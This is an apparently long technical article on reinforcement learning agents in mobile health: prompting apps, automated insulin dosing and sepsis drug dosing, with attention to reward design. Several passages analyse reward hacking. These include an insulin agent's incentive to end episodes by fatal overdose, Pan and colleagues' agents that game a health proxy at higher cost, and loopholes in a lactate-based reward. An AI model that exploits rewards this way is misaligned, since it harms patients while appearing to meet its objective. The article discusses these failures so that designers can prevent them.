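A phone collects a new schedule only when its owner opens the app. For the first two weeks, an old schedule still uses the agent's policy, but with an outdated guess about the person's brushing. After that, it sends prompts with a probability of 50%, regardless of how many the person has already had. Someone who hasn't opened the app for three weeks could get prompts more often than most participants did, even though the designers had the most reason to fear losing that person.

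The opposite fault also occurred early in the trial, when staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The agent was working properly, but another program had not waited long enough for the agent's answers and had sent blank schedules to some phones. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff also used a check, which works like a constraint, for whether the agent itself had assigned an unreasonable number of prompts. They never found that it had.

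The same paper describes MiWaves, an app intended to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. In spring 2024, its agent decided twice a day whether to prompt each of 122 participants, who took part for 30 days. The reward was based on how much participants engaged with the app and its prompts. This reward falls when people stop responding, but it could stay high if they kept using the app without cutting down on cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without recording the removals in the agent's software. As a result, the software gave one participant a decision meant for another, a fault the team fixed within a day.

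The MiWaves trial also had no control group, and the 2026 paper covers how both systems ran, not their effects on brushing or cannabis use. Its results are reassuring about the number of prompts the agents assigned, but they don't show whether participants found later prompts as useful as the first.

### HeartSteps and the value of waiting

According to Trella and colleagues, the HeartSteps agent is also a modified bandit with a term for the delayed effect of a message, but that term depends only on the messages a person has already received. The term is a proxy value that estimates how much future reward one more message would sacrifice. In Oralytics, the designers set the penalty by hand, and it also depends on how well the person has been brushing.

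A small invented example shows how an agent can calculate a value of this kind. Suppose a walking suggestion adds 100 steps if the previous decision was to stay silent, but only 40 if the person has just had another suggestion. The discount factor is 0.9 per decision. The best policy is to alternate between a suggestion and silence. Let $V_r$ be the value of a rested person and $V_d$ the value of one who has just had a suggestion:

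$$V_r=100+0.9\,V_d,\qquad V_d=0.9\,V_r$$

The solution is $V_r=526$ and $V_d=474$. Another suggestion would add 40 steps now, but it would leave the person in the second state instead of the first, which loses 0.9 × (526 − 474), or about 47 steps. The agent therefore waits, whereas a plain bandit would send the suggestion to gain the 40 steps.

If repeated suggestions added 60 steps instead of 40, the same calculation would put the future loss at 36 steps, and the agent would send a suggestion every time. A fixed penalty would not adjust to the larger effect. But a proxy value's accuracy depends on its simplified model of how people recover from messages, and Trella and colleagues point out that the HeartSteps team did not test its proxy value in simulations with delayed effects.

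The HeartSteps team did have records of how people responded to real suggestions. In the first study, HeartSteps V1, sedentary adults received suggestions at random for 42 days. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which presents the agent, reports 37 participants and a 30% chance of a suggestion at each of five times a day. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) reports 44 participants and a 60% chance, perhaps because it counts more kinds of suggestion. The team used the V1 data to set the agent's starting estimates and build a simulator.

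The analysis with 44 participants also compared two policies that nobody had followed in the study. One always sends a suggestion when the person is available, and the other sends one only when the available person is at home or at work, where people might find it easier to respond. Always sending had an estimated average outcome of 3.13. The difference between the two policies had a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.22, so there was no evidence that the selective policy was better.

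This null result doesn't show that the two policies are equally good. It also covers only one form of restraint, based on where people are rather than how many suggestions they have recently had. Someone who works from home could get just as many suggestions under the selective policy, and might tire of them just as quickly.

In the next study, the 90-day HeartSteps V2, the agent controlled the suggestions sent to people with mildly raised blood pressure. The study was still running when *Personalized HeartSteps* appeared, so that paper can't show whether the proxy value kept people responsive. Comparing later versions with earlier ones wouldn't show this either, because the participants, technology and messages changed across the four deployments, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* notes.

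### A longer trial of Oralytics

A randomised trial of Oralytics may provide better evidence. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. According to its listing on Veeva, the trial lasts 19 weeks for each participant, nearly twice as long as the first trial. Both groups receive standard feedback on their brushing, but only one also gets personalised coaching, in which an agent adjusts the timing, frequency and content of the prompts.

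The comparison between the groups will test the whole coaching package. If the package helps, the cause could be the messages, the rewards for brushing or the agent's timing, and an agent with no penalty for recent prompts might have done just as well. To test that penalty directly, researchers would have to give some participants an agent with it and others the same agent without it. They could then send both groups prompts at the same randomly chosen times in the final weeks and compare how much each prompt still improved brushing.

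## Automatic insulin dosing

An unneeded dose of insulin can put a patient in a coma, so it is far more dangerous than an unneeded reminder to brush one's teeth. An agent that controls an insulin pump chooses a dose every few minutes, often while the patient is asleep. Researchers have therefore trained and tested such agents mostly on simulated patients.

### Glucose, insulin and the closed loop

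Insulin is a hormone that lowers blood glucose (blood sugar). In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the cells that produce insulin, so patients have to take it for life. They need a small background supply (basal insulin) and larger doses at meals (boluses). *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) gives the usual target range as 70 to 180 mg/dL. Clinicians aim to keep glucose in this range more than 70% of the time and below it less than 4% of the time.

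In a closed-loop system, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Most commercial systems use one of two classical algorithms, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022). A PID controller sets the dose from the difference between glucose and its target, the sum of past differences and the current rate of change. Model predictive control uses a simplified model of the body to forecast glucose and plans doses from the forecast. Many systems are hybrids, so the patient still has to enter meals.

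Too much insulin without a meal can cause dangerously low glucose within the hour, while too little leaves glucose high, and most of the resulting harm, such as damage to small blood vessels, builds up over years. The pump can't remove insulin it has delivered, so an agent that doses for a meal that never comes can only stop the pump and wait. Emerson and colleagues treat each dose as active for four hours.

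In insulin dosing, a needless dose corresponds to a false alarm and a delayed dose to a late alert. The 2019 sepsis score penalized a missed alert far more than a false one. With insulin, however, a needless dose is usually more dangerous than a delayed one, so a cautious agent doses less readily.

### The Magni risk function

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, wrote this asymmetry into the reward. At each step, their agent receives the negative of the Magni risk function, which diabetes researchers published in 2007. For a glucose level $g$ in mg/dL,

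$$\text{risk}(g)=10\Big[3.5506\big((\ln g)^{0.8353}-3.7932\big)\Big]^2$$

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk | Extra risk if glucose moves 10 mg/dL further from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84.3 | 45 |
| 70 | 25.0 | 13 |
| 140 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 17.6 | 2.4 |

The risk is lowest at a glucose level of about 139 mg/dL. A level of 40 is slightly closer to that point than 250 is, but its risk is nearly five times as high. A drop from 40 adds almost twenty times as much risk as an equal rise from 250.

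The constants need checking because the papers print them differently. Fox and colleagues give the first one as 3.35506 and leave out the inner brackets. They also state that the risk should be 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. The formula above, from Emerson and colleagues, meets this condition, but the version Fox and colleagues print gives 553 and 1,087. In that version the risk is lowest at 3 mg/dL, so an agent trained on it would learn to give fatal overdoses. Their agents did not do this, so the printed version is surely a misprint.

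Other papers only partly agree. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) has the same constants as Emerson and colleagues. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* uses 3.35506 inside the correct brackets, which does little harm because it shrinks every risk by 11%. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prints 3.35506, and gives glucose in mmol/L although the constants are meant for mg/dL. A team that copies a reward from a paper should calculate a few values by hand before training.

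The risk function implies a threshold for giving insulin. Suppose the agent suspects that a patient has started a meal. A full dose will leave glucose at 140 if there is a meal and bring it down to 40 if there isn't. Without a dose, glucose will rise to 250 after a meal and otherwise stay at 140. In the formula $F/(F+B+M)$, the needless dose costs 84.3 points, and dosing for a real meal saves 17.6, so the agent should dose only if the probability of a meal is above

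$$\frac{84.3}{84.3+17.6}\approx 83\%$$

Under the sepsis score, an alert at onset was worthwhile at a risk of 3%.

This calculation compares single readings, but the agent adds up the risk over time. If the high glucose lasted four times as long as the low, the threshold would be 54%. In the sum, an hour at 40 mg/dL also counts the same as 4.8 hours at 250. Emerson and colleagues describe levels below 40 as life-threatening, so many doctors would probably disagree that the two are equally harmful.

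### Why ending an episode needs a penalty

Risk is never negative, so the reward is never positive, and an agent can limit its losses by ending the episode early. In these simulations, an episode ends when glucose leaves the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, so the agent may earn a higher total reward by killing the patient.

Suppose an agent is managing a patient badly, with glucose stuck at 280. Each five-minute step loses 25 points. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fox and colleagues used, carrying on forever is worth

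$$-\frac{25}{1-0.99}=-2{,}500$$

Suppose a large overdose would end the episode in two hours, or 24 steps, with an average risk of 80 on the way. The total is then

$$-80\times\frac{1-0.99^{24}}{1-0.99}\approx-1{,}715$$

so the agent should give the overdose. An agent that kept the average risk at 6.5 would lose only 650 points by carrying on and would have no such reason. The danger is therefore greatest early in training, when the agent controls glucose poorly.

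Fox and colleagues subtract 100,000 points when an overdose ends an episode. After discounting, the overdose is worth about −80,000 points, so even poor glucose control scores higher. On six of the virtual patients, the penalty reduced the share of ten-day test runs with a catastrophic failure, defined as glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%.

A day is 288 steps, so discounting reduces the penalty for a failure a day ahead to only about 5,500 points. The penalty also doesn't apply until glucose falls to 10 mg/dL. Between 40 and 10 mg/dL, where a real patient might already be unconscious, the agent loses only the points for ordinary risk, which reach 211 per step at 20 mg/dL.

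Adding a constant to the reward can also remove the incentive to end an episode early. When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained agent to a new patient, they dropped the large penalty and added 100 points to every step's reward. A step at 280 mg/dL then earns 75 points instead of losing 25, so a longer episode is usually worth more. They found that returns varied less during training without the penalty.

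The adapted agent had no failures before it trained on the new patient's data. Its failure rate rose to 0.5% after five rounds of training and ended at 0.22%. Fox and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to dose too aggressively. They did not test whether keeping the penalty would have prevented this.

### Results on simulated patients

Fox and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, which American regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials. Its 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. The agent received four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and chose a dose every five minutes. It was trained with soft actor-critic, a method that also rewards the agent for varying its choices during training.

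The agent was compared with PID control and with a fixed basal rate plus calculated meal doses. Some controllers received accurate meal announcements. The table gives medians over the test runs, except in the last column.

| Controller | Meal announcements | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time above 180 | Risk | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 8.9 | 0.12% |
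| Agent trained for each patient | No | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 6.5 | 0.07% |
| Agent adapted from another patient | No | 71.9% | 1.0% | 26.6% | 6.8 | 0.22% |
| Fixed basal rate and meal doses | Yes | 71.1% | 2.6% | 23.9% | 8.3 | 0.26% |
| PID and meal doses | Yes | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% | 8.3 | 0.00% |
| Agent and meal doses | Yes | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 4.2 | 0.00% |

The agent hardly improved time in range. It mainly reduced low glucose while increasing high glucose, a trade-off the reward was designed to favour. When Fox and colleagues instead rewarded time in range or closeness to a target value, low glucose was more common. They tuned the PID controllers to minimise the same risk, so the agent's advantage must come from what it can learn to do, such as recognizing a meal from the sensor readings. Its insulin delivery peaked 30 minutes after a meal, compared with about 60 minutes for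 PID.

The abstract gives a much larger reduction in total time with low glucose, from 4,610 days to 6. That doesn't fit the detailed results. Each method had 9,000 runs of ten days, and for the agent with meal doses, the upper quartile of time with low glucose was 0.9%. The top quarter of runs alone would therefore add up to at least about 200 days.

The reward was only one source of the agent's caution. Fox and colleagues also tested other design choices:

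| Design choice | Virtual patients | Failure rate without it | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for ending an episode | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| New random meals and sensor noise in each training episode | 7 | 2.05% | 0.15% |
| Half of the network's output range means "no insulin" | 1 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Choosing among saved versions of the agent, after rejecting any that let glucose fall below 30 | 30 | Almost half | 0.07% |

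The tests used different patients, so the rows can't be used to rank the choices. The last choice is a constraint that people applied after training. Without it, agents still failed in nearly a fifth of runs, even when the saved version with the lowest average risk was chosen. A good average score evidently did not guarantee a safe agent, even though the score penalized low glucose heavily.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. The adapted agent failed in 20 of its 9,000 runs, but none of the failures occurred in the first 450 runs, which covered more than 12 years of simulated life. If the true failure rate is 0.22% and runs are independent, a set of 450 runs would contain no failures 37% of the time.

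The simulator may overstate these failure rates because its virtual patients never eat sugar to correct low blood sugar, but it may also understate them because it leaves out exercise, stress and illness. Training was also impractical for a real patient, since it took the equivalent of 16.5 years of data per person for an agent trained from scratch and more than two years for an adapted one.

### Learning from another controller's records

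Emerson and colleagues trained their agents offline to avoid dangerous experiments. For each of the same 30 virtual patients, a PID controller with some random variation produced 208 days of records. The agents learned from these records with the Magni reward and the 100,000-point penalty. The PID controller or the agent set the basal insulin, and a separate formula set the boluses.

They tested three offline algorithms. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the agent to actions resembling those in the records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions not in the records, which is a form of pessimism. TD3-BC adds a term to the training objective that favours imitating the recorded doses. They compared these with an online agent, similar to that of Fox and colleagues, that learned by trial and error.

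| Method | Time in range | Time below 70 | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Online agent | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

All three offline agents had the same reward and the same kind of records but differed considerably in caution. CQL almost eliminated low glucose but left patients above the range for about 44% of the time, compared with about 33% for BCQ. That difference came from the algorithm, not the Magni function.

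TD3-BC had the best balance, keeping patients in range for 53 more minutes a day than PID and halving the time below 70. The size of its advantage in reward is less certain. Emerson and colleagues report an overall reward of −49,077 for PID, but PID's rewards for children, adolescents and adults average −39,221, and the two figures should match because the groups are the same size. TD3-BC's losses are 23% smaller than PID's on the overall figures but only 6% smaller on the group averages.

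The comparison is harsh on the online agent because Emerson and colleagues tested its final version. They did so because a device that keeps learning can't return to the version that performed best. Fox and colleagues had found that final versions failed in almost half of runs and selected earlier ones instead. The 13.3% figure therefore reflects the choice of version to test as much as it reflects online learning.

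How safely an offline agent doses insulin also depends on the controller that produced its training records. Emerson and colleagues ranked PID settings by their reward and trained TD3-BC, which stays close to the recorded actions, on records from the 20th-best. The agent improved on that controller, with 3.9 percentage points more time in range and 4.7 points less time with low glucose. But compared with an agent trained on the best controller's records, it had 13.2 points less time in range and 8.1 points more time with low glucose.

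Gaps in the sensor data caused a different problem. The researchers filled missing readings with the target glucose value to keep the PID controller from giving large doses without a real reading. TD3-BC could not distinguish these values from real readings, and its time in range fell by about 7 percentage points.

### Newer simulations and the route to patients

The 2020 and 2022 results are now historical, but several newer studies still use the Magni function. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* uses it to train a safe starting policy, then uses labels from −1 to +1 for how well each dose fits a patient's goals. The researchers wrote the preference functions that produce these labels, so the labels don't yet show what patients would choose.

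*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) combines a neural forecast of glucose with reinforcement learning. It simulated each virtual adult for 44 days and used the last 14 for evaluation. Constraints on the agent's actions limited each dose to 3 units and required a short wait between doses.

In *GUIDE*, Khamesian, Balaji and Shi (2026) test an agent that recommends carbohydrates as well as insulin boluses, using a glucose predictor trained on real sensor data. They favour conservative offline learning. The option to recommend carbohydrates matters for the reward because a snack can counteract an overdose. A needless dose then does less harm, provided the patient is awake and follows the advice, so the agent can dose at a lower probability of a meal.

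The patient evidence that Emerson and colleagues cite comes from trials of hybrid closed-loop systems, most of which use the classical algorithms. The trials associated these systems with more time in range in adults and children. For learned controllers, the 2025 forecasting study cites the danger of insulin dosing as its reason for not experimenting on patients. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* adds that patients and clinicians have difficulty trusting a network that recommends a dose without explaining it, and a simulator can't show whether they would accept the network's advice.

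### Good health scores at a higher cost

Fox and colleagues warned that their reward might lead to excessive insulin use, because it doesn't penalize insulin itself. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this omission as a case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward but fails at the real aim. They trained agents in the same glucose simulator to reduce a measure of health risk, then evaluated them on the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. The health-risk measure was a proxy for the designers' real aim of limiting that cost.

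Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose further but gave more insulin. With insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low glucose at \$1,350, their treatment cost more in total. The more capable agents therefore did better on the proxy but worse on the stated goal. This decline was gradual, whereas in some of the paper's other simulations, such as one of motorway traffic, behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

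At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin. If a larger network gave a patient 5 extra units a day, it would have to prevent a visit every 2.3 years to cover the cost. It is debatable whether spending that money would be wrong, because the calculation leaves out long-term complications and the fear and danger of a severe low, and many patients would pay the extra \$1.60 a day to avoid these. The experiment shows that better optimisation can move an agent away from a goal its reward omits, but it is weaker evidence that the agent treated patients badly.

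A designer can include a penalty for drug use in the objective. *Optimal regulation of blood glucose level in Type I diabetes* minimises a weighted sum of glucose risk, insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. It also limits the total amount of each drug. The designer must then choose the weight on insulin, and too large a weight would make the controller withhold treatment.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

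Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested that opposite error with a proxy reward that prioritized saving money on insulin, although the true goal was the patient's health. Their trusted policy was a network trained to imitate a PID controller. Under that policy, the proxy and the true reward were correlated, so the proxy would have looked reasonable to someone who examined only ordinary treatment.

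An agent that optimised the proxy freely did terribly. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried penalties for departing from the trusted policy, which can mean departing from its doses or from the situations that result. To measure the second kind of departure, they used the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, which records how often policy $\pi$ visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The agent maximises

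$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1$$

where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is its expected proxy reward, $\mu_{\text{base}}$ the occupancy measure of the trusted policy and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If the two policies behave identically, $\chi^2$ is zero.

In an invented example, the trusted policy gives a reduced dose 10% of the time, and glucose is high 10% of the time. A new policy gives a reduced dose 20% of the time, so $\chi^2$ for the doses is only 0.11. But small shortfalls accumulate, and if glucose ends up high 80% of the time, $\chi^2$ for the glucose levels is 5.4. A penalty based on doses would be small despite this large change in glucose.

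The results follow this pattern. Each figure is the median true reward from five training runs, in thousands, and higher is better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty for departing | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on doses | −74.8 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on states | −54.7 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on states and doses together | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | −43.4 |

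With the penalty on both states and doses, the agent achieved 86% of the improvement possible with the true reward, but with the penalty on doses alone, it did slightly worse than the trusted policy. KL divergence, another common measure of distance, gave similar results in the glucose task.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, any policy that beats the trusted policy on the penalized objective also beats it on the true reward. Here $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the trusted policy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under that policy. The guarantee covers only policies whose states and actions also occur under the trusted one, so it excludes a better treatment that the PID controller never tried. They also show that in some problems no policy beats the trusted one on the penalized objective, even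 though better policies exist.

A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate $r$ exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the best result for each kind of penalty, judged by the true reward. A hospital would have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing the true reward, although penalties on occupancy worked over a wider range of values than penalties on doses. The paper gives the health results as total rewards, not as time in range or time with low glucose, so it is hard to tell how much safer −47.6 would be for a patient than −72.6.

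## Fluid and vasopressor dosing in sepsis

A sepsis patient whose blood pressure falls too low needs fluid through a vein and often a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Staff may have to adjust both for days. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, explain that different dosing strategies have led to quite different death rates and that the best one remains unclear. Several teams have therefore tried to learn a strategy from hospital records, without being able to test new doses.

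### A reward for survival alone

The best-known of these agents is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive care stays. Every four hours it chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which gives 25 possible actions. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, give its reward as 100 points if the patient survives and −100 if not, with nothing in between. A stay of $T$ steps therefore returns

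$$G=\pm100\,\gamma^{T-1}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and 72 hours of records, survival is worth 84 points at the start, whatever doses the patient received along the way. A stay with a steady, moderate dose of vasopressor for three days earns the same 84 points as one in which the patient swings between no drug and the highest level every four hours and her blood pressure swings too, as long as both patients survive.

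This reward penalises abrupt dose changes only when they cause a death, and even then the effect may be too small for the agent to detect. Suppose abrupt changes raise the risk of death from 13% to 14%. That difference would be twice its standard error only with about 9,000 patients who had abrupt changes and another 9,000 who did not. A typical sepsis dataset has some 20,000 patients, and the agent has to divide them among many states and 25 actions.

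Designers also have to decide which deaths count. The AI Clinician's reward depends on survival at 90 days. Jia and colleagues also prefer this measure, because some patients go home to die and would otherwise count as successes. Xu and colleagues count only deaths in intensive care. They argue that an agent can't control what happens two months after discharge, and that penalising it for such deaths may make it too conservative.

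### Points for getting better

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had already tried a reward with intermediate steps. They used the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. For every four-hour step except the last, the reward is

$$r_t=-0.025\,[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0]-0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA}-2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

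where $\Delta$ means the change over the step and the bracket equals 1 if the score is above zero and hasn't moved. At the end the agent gains 15 points for survival or loses 15 for death. Raghu and colleagues chose the constants so that the intermediate rewards would not eclipse the final one. The function tanh limits the lactate term to 2 points.

| Change over one step | Points |
|---|---|
| SOFA falls from 8 to 6 | +0.25 |
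| SOFA stays at 8 | −0.025 |
| Lactate falls by 1 mmol/L | +1.52 |
| Lactate rises by 4 mmol/L | −2.00 |

If lactate is in the usual units, a fall of 1 earns the agent as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA, which is half the scale. The limit on the lactate term also lets the agent gain reward when lactate has not improved overall. If a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, it returns to its starting level, but the agent gains about 4 points. The bicycle-riding agent in Klassen's slides exploited the same kind of flaw by riding in circles. Fluids and vasopressors may not control lactate closely enough for an agent to exploit this, but a true potential function would have ruled it out.

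The formula contains no dose, so it doesn't reward gentle treatment either. Raghu and colleagues trained their agent on 17,898 patients and report that it used vasopressors sparingly, as physicians did. Jia and colleagues adapted an agent with the same intermediate reward, and their version recommended a vasopressor 38% of the time, whereas clinicians had given one 15% of the time. The two studies differ in their patients, inputs and definition of death, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but this reward evidently doesn't guarantee sparing use of vasopressors.

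An intermediate reward can still reduce treatment indirectly. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) rewarded the agent when a patient's predicted risk of death fell. Adding this reward mainly led the agent to give less fluid to patients who were not in sepsis, presumably because more fluid did not lower their risk.

### Abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

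The body clears half a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes. Jia and colleagues explain that a sudden cut in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can cause very high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Abrupt changes matter less for fluids because they act over hours.

The five vasopressor levels in this study have median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Jia and colleagues counted the test patients who had at least one single-step jump between the lowest and highest levels. They then modified the agent and counted again.

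| | Clinicians | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with such a jump (of 2,160) | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |

The modification doesn't work through the reward, and it isn't a hard limit. Jia and colleagues added the change from the previous vasopressor dose to the state, so that the agent could take it into account. They also added a term to the training loss, the error that the neural network learns to minimise:

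$$\lambda_2\max(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,\;0)$$

Here $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one. The threshold of 0.75 is very permissive, because a jump from the second-lowest level to the highest is 0.746 and so incurs no penalty. The agent can therefore go from no drug to the maximum dose in two steps without penalty if it gives the second-lowest dose in between.

The penalty as printed also gives almost no guidance to ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights according to the effects of tiny changes in them. The recommended dose is the one with the highest estimated value, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that choice the same. The new state feature may therefore have contributed more than the penalty, but Jia and colleagues introduced the two together.

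They could have put the penalty in the reward instead, with the previous dose in the state. Penalizing each jump in dose would affect earlier decisions through the Bellman equation, so the agent could learn to raise the dose gradually when a patient is likely to need more. A mask would prevent all jumps, including the occasional one that saves a patient in sudden collapse.

Jia and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy. Both scored higher than the clinicians' policy, but the original agent seemed better than the safer one. This is expected because the reward counts survival, organ failure and lactate but not jumps in dose. Avoiding jumps will therefore look worse by this measure unless it also improves one of those three.

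### Treatments to avoid

In 2021 Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. Instead of looking for the best treatment, they looked for treatments that lead to a medical dead-end, meaning a state from which the patient will die whatever staff do next. One of their agents receives −1 for a death and nothing otherwise, without discounting. Its value $Q_D(s,a)$ is then minus the probability that the patient dies after treatment $a$ even if every later decision is the best one. A safe policy should choose that treatment with a probability of at most

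$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment carries an 80% risk of death even with the best possible follow-up, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. It may never choose a treatment that always leads to death.

The information in this value is not new. Without discounting, a reward of ±100 for survival gives

$$Q(s,a)=100\,\big(1+2Q_D(s,a)\big)$$

provided every stay ends in survival or death, so both rewards rank treatments in the same order. The difference lies in how the agent uses the ranking. Picking the single best of 25 actions requires accurate estimates for all of them, while ruling out a terrible one requires only enough evidence that it is terrible. That seems a more realistic use of a few thousand records.

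The method still can't distinguish a dangerous drug from one that doctors give to dying patients, unless the recorded state includes their reason for giving it. It also accounts only for death, so it doesn't detect a jump that the patient survives.

### Doses close to the records

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, warn that an agent can do harm when it generalises beyond what clinicians have actually done. Conservative Q-learning, one of the offline methods in the insulin studies, tries to prevent this by changing what the network minimises:

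$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The second part is the usual error, where $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded action and $y$ is the target from the Bellman equation. The first part lowers the estimates for all actions and raises the estimate for the recorded one. With a separate estimate for every state and action, the minimum lies at

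$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

Here $\beta(a)$ is the share of similar patients to whom clinicians gave $a$, and $p(a)$ is $a$'s share of the sum of $e^{Q}$ over all actions. The rarer an action is in the records, the more its estimate drops.

Suppose the choice is between a high vasopressor dose and none, with $\alpha=0.5$:

| True value of high dose | True value of no dose | Clinicians gave high dose | Estimate for high dose | Estimate for no dose | Agent's choice |
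|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2% | −0.96 | 1.05 | No dose |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.42 | 1.08 | High dose |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 98% | 1.05 | −0.96 | High dose |

The agent is cautious only where the clinicians were cautious. In the first row it withholds a dose that would have helped, and in the last row it gives a high dose that the patient would have been better off without.

More data from the same hospital wouldn't change any of these rows, because the formula uses shares rather than numbers of patients. The preference therefore persists, unlike the pessimism in the earlier example, which faded as records of the rare action accumulated. Under the test that separates goals from side effects, the preference is a side effect, because it disappears if the designers switch to an ordinary Q-learning algorithm and can reverse if they move to a hospital with different habits.

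It may not prevent abrupt changes either. Clinicians often give no vasopressor and sometimes give a high dose, so both can be common among patients with similar readings. If the state leaves out the previous dose, the algorithm can't detect when a recommendation would switch a patient from one to the other.

### Potentials written by a language model

Xu and colleagues propose medR, in which a large language model writes the reward as computer code. It first selects the most important readings from a statistical summary of the data, and clinicians check the selection. For sepsis these were SOFA, base excess, lactate, urine output, blood pressure and heart rate. The model then writes 20 candidate rewards of the form

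$$R=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda C(a_t)$$

with the potential

$$\Phi(s_t,t)=\delta(t)\sum_f \omega_f\,S_f\,U_f$$

For each reading $f$, the survival score $S_f$ is highest in the healthy range, and the confidence weight $U_f$ shrinks as the measurement gets older. With the six-hour decay constant in the sample code, a twelve-hour-old reading keeps 14% of its weight. The weights $\omega_f$ set the importance of each reading, and $\delta(t)$ shrinks the potential over the stay. The term $C$ penalizes larger doses, making this the only one of these rewards with an explicit penalty on treatment.

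Xu and colleagues compare each candidate's total reward per patient with three measures from the records. This total should be higher for patients who survived with stable organ function, lower where measurements were old, and higher where patients improved on small doses. They choose the candidate that best balances the three criteria.

Do these potentials leave the best policy unchanged, as the theorem of Ng and colleagues promises? They do not, and Xu and colleagues prove as much for the dose charge. Adding up the reward over a stay gives

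$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,T)-\Phi(s_0,0)-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tC(a_t)$$

The charge for doses doesn't cancel, so the agent prefers smaller doses. The theorem preserves the best policy for an original reward, but medR has no original reward, because Xu and colleagues deliberately leave survival out and use it only to choose between candidates. They also let the final potential differ from zero, which breaks the condition that Grześ identified. This nonzero final potential is the agent's only incentive to make patients better. Without it, every policy would score the same apart from the doses, and the best policy would never treat anybody.

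That incentive can be very small. In the sample code for sepsis, the potential is at most 1 and its decay halves it every 48 hours. With hourly steps and $\gamma=0.99$, a perfectly healthy patient at hour 72 is worth

$$0.99^{72}\times0.5^{72/48}\approx0.17$$

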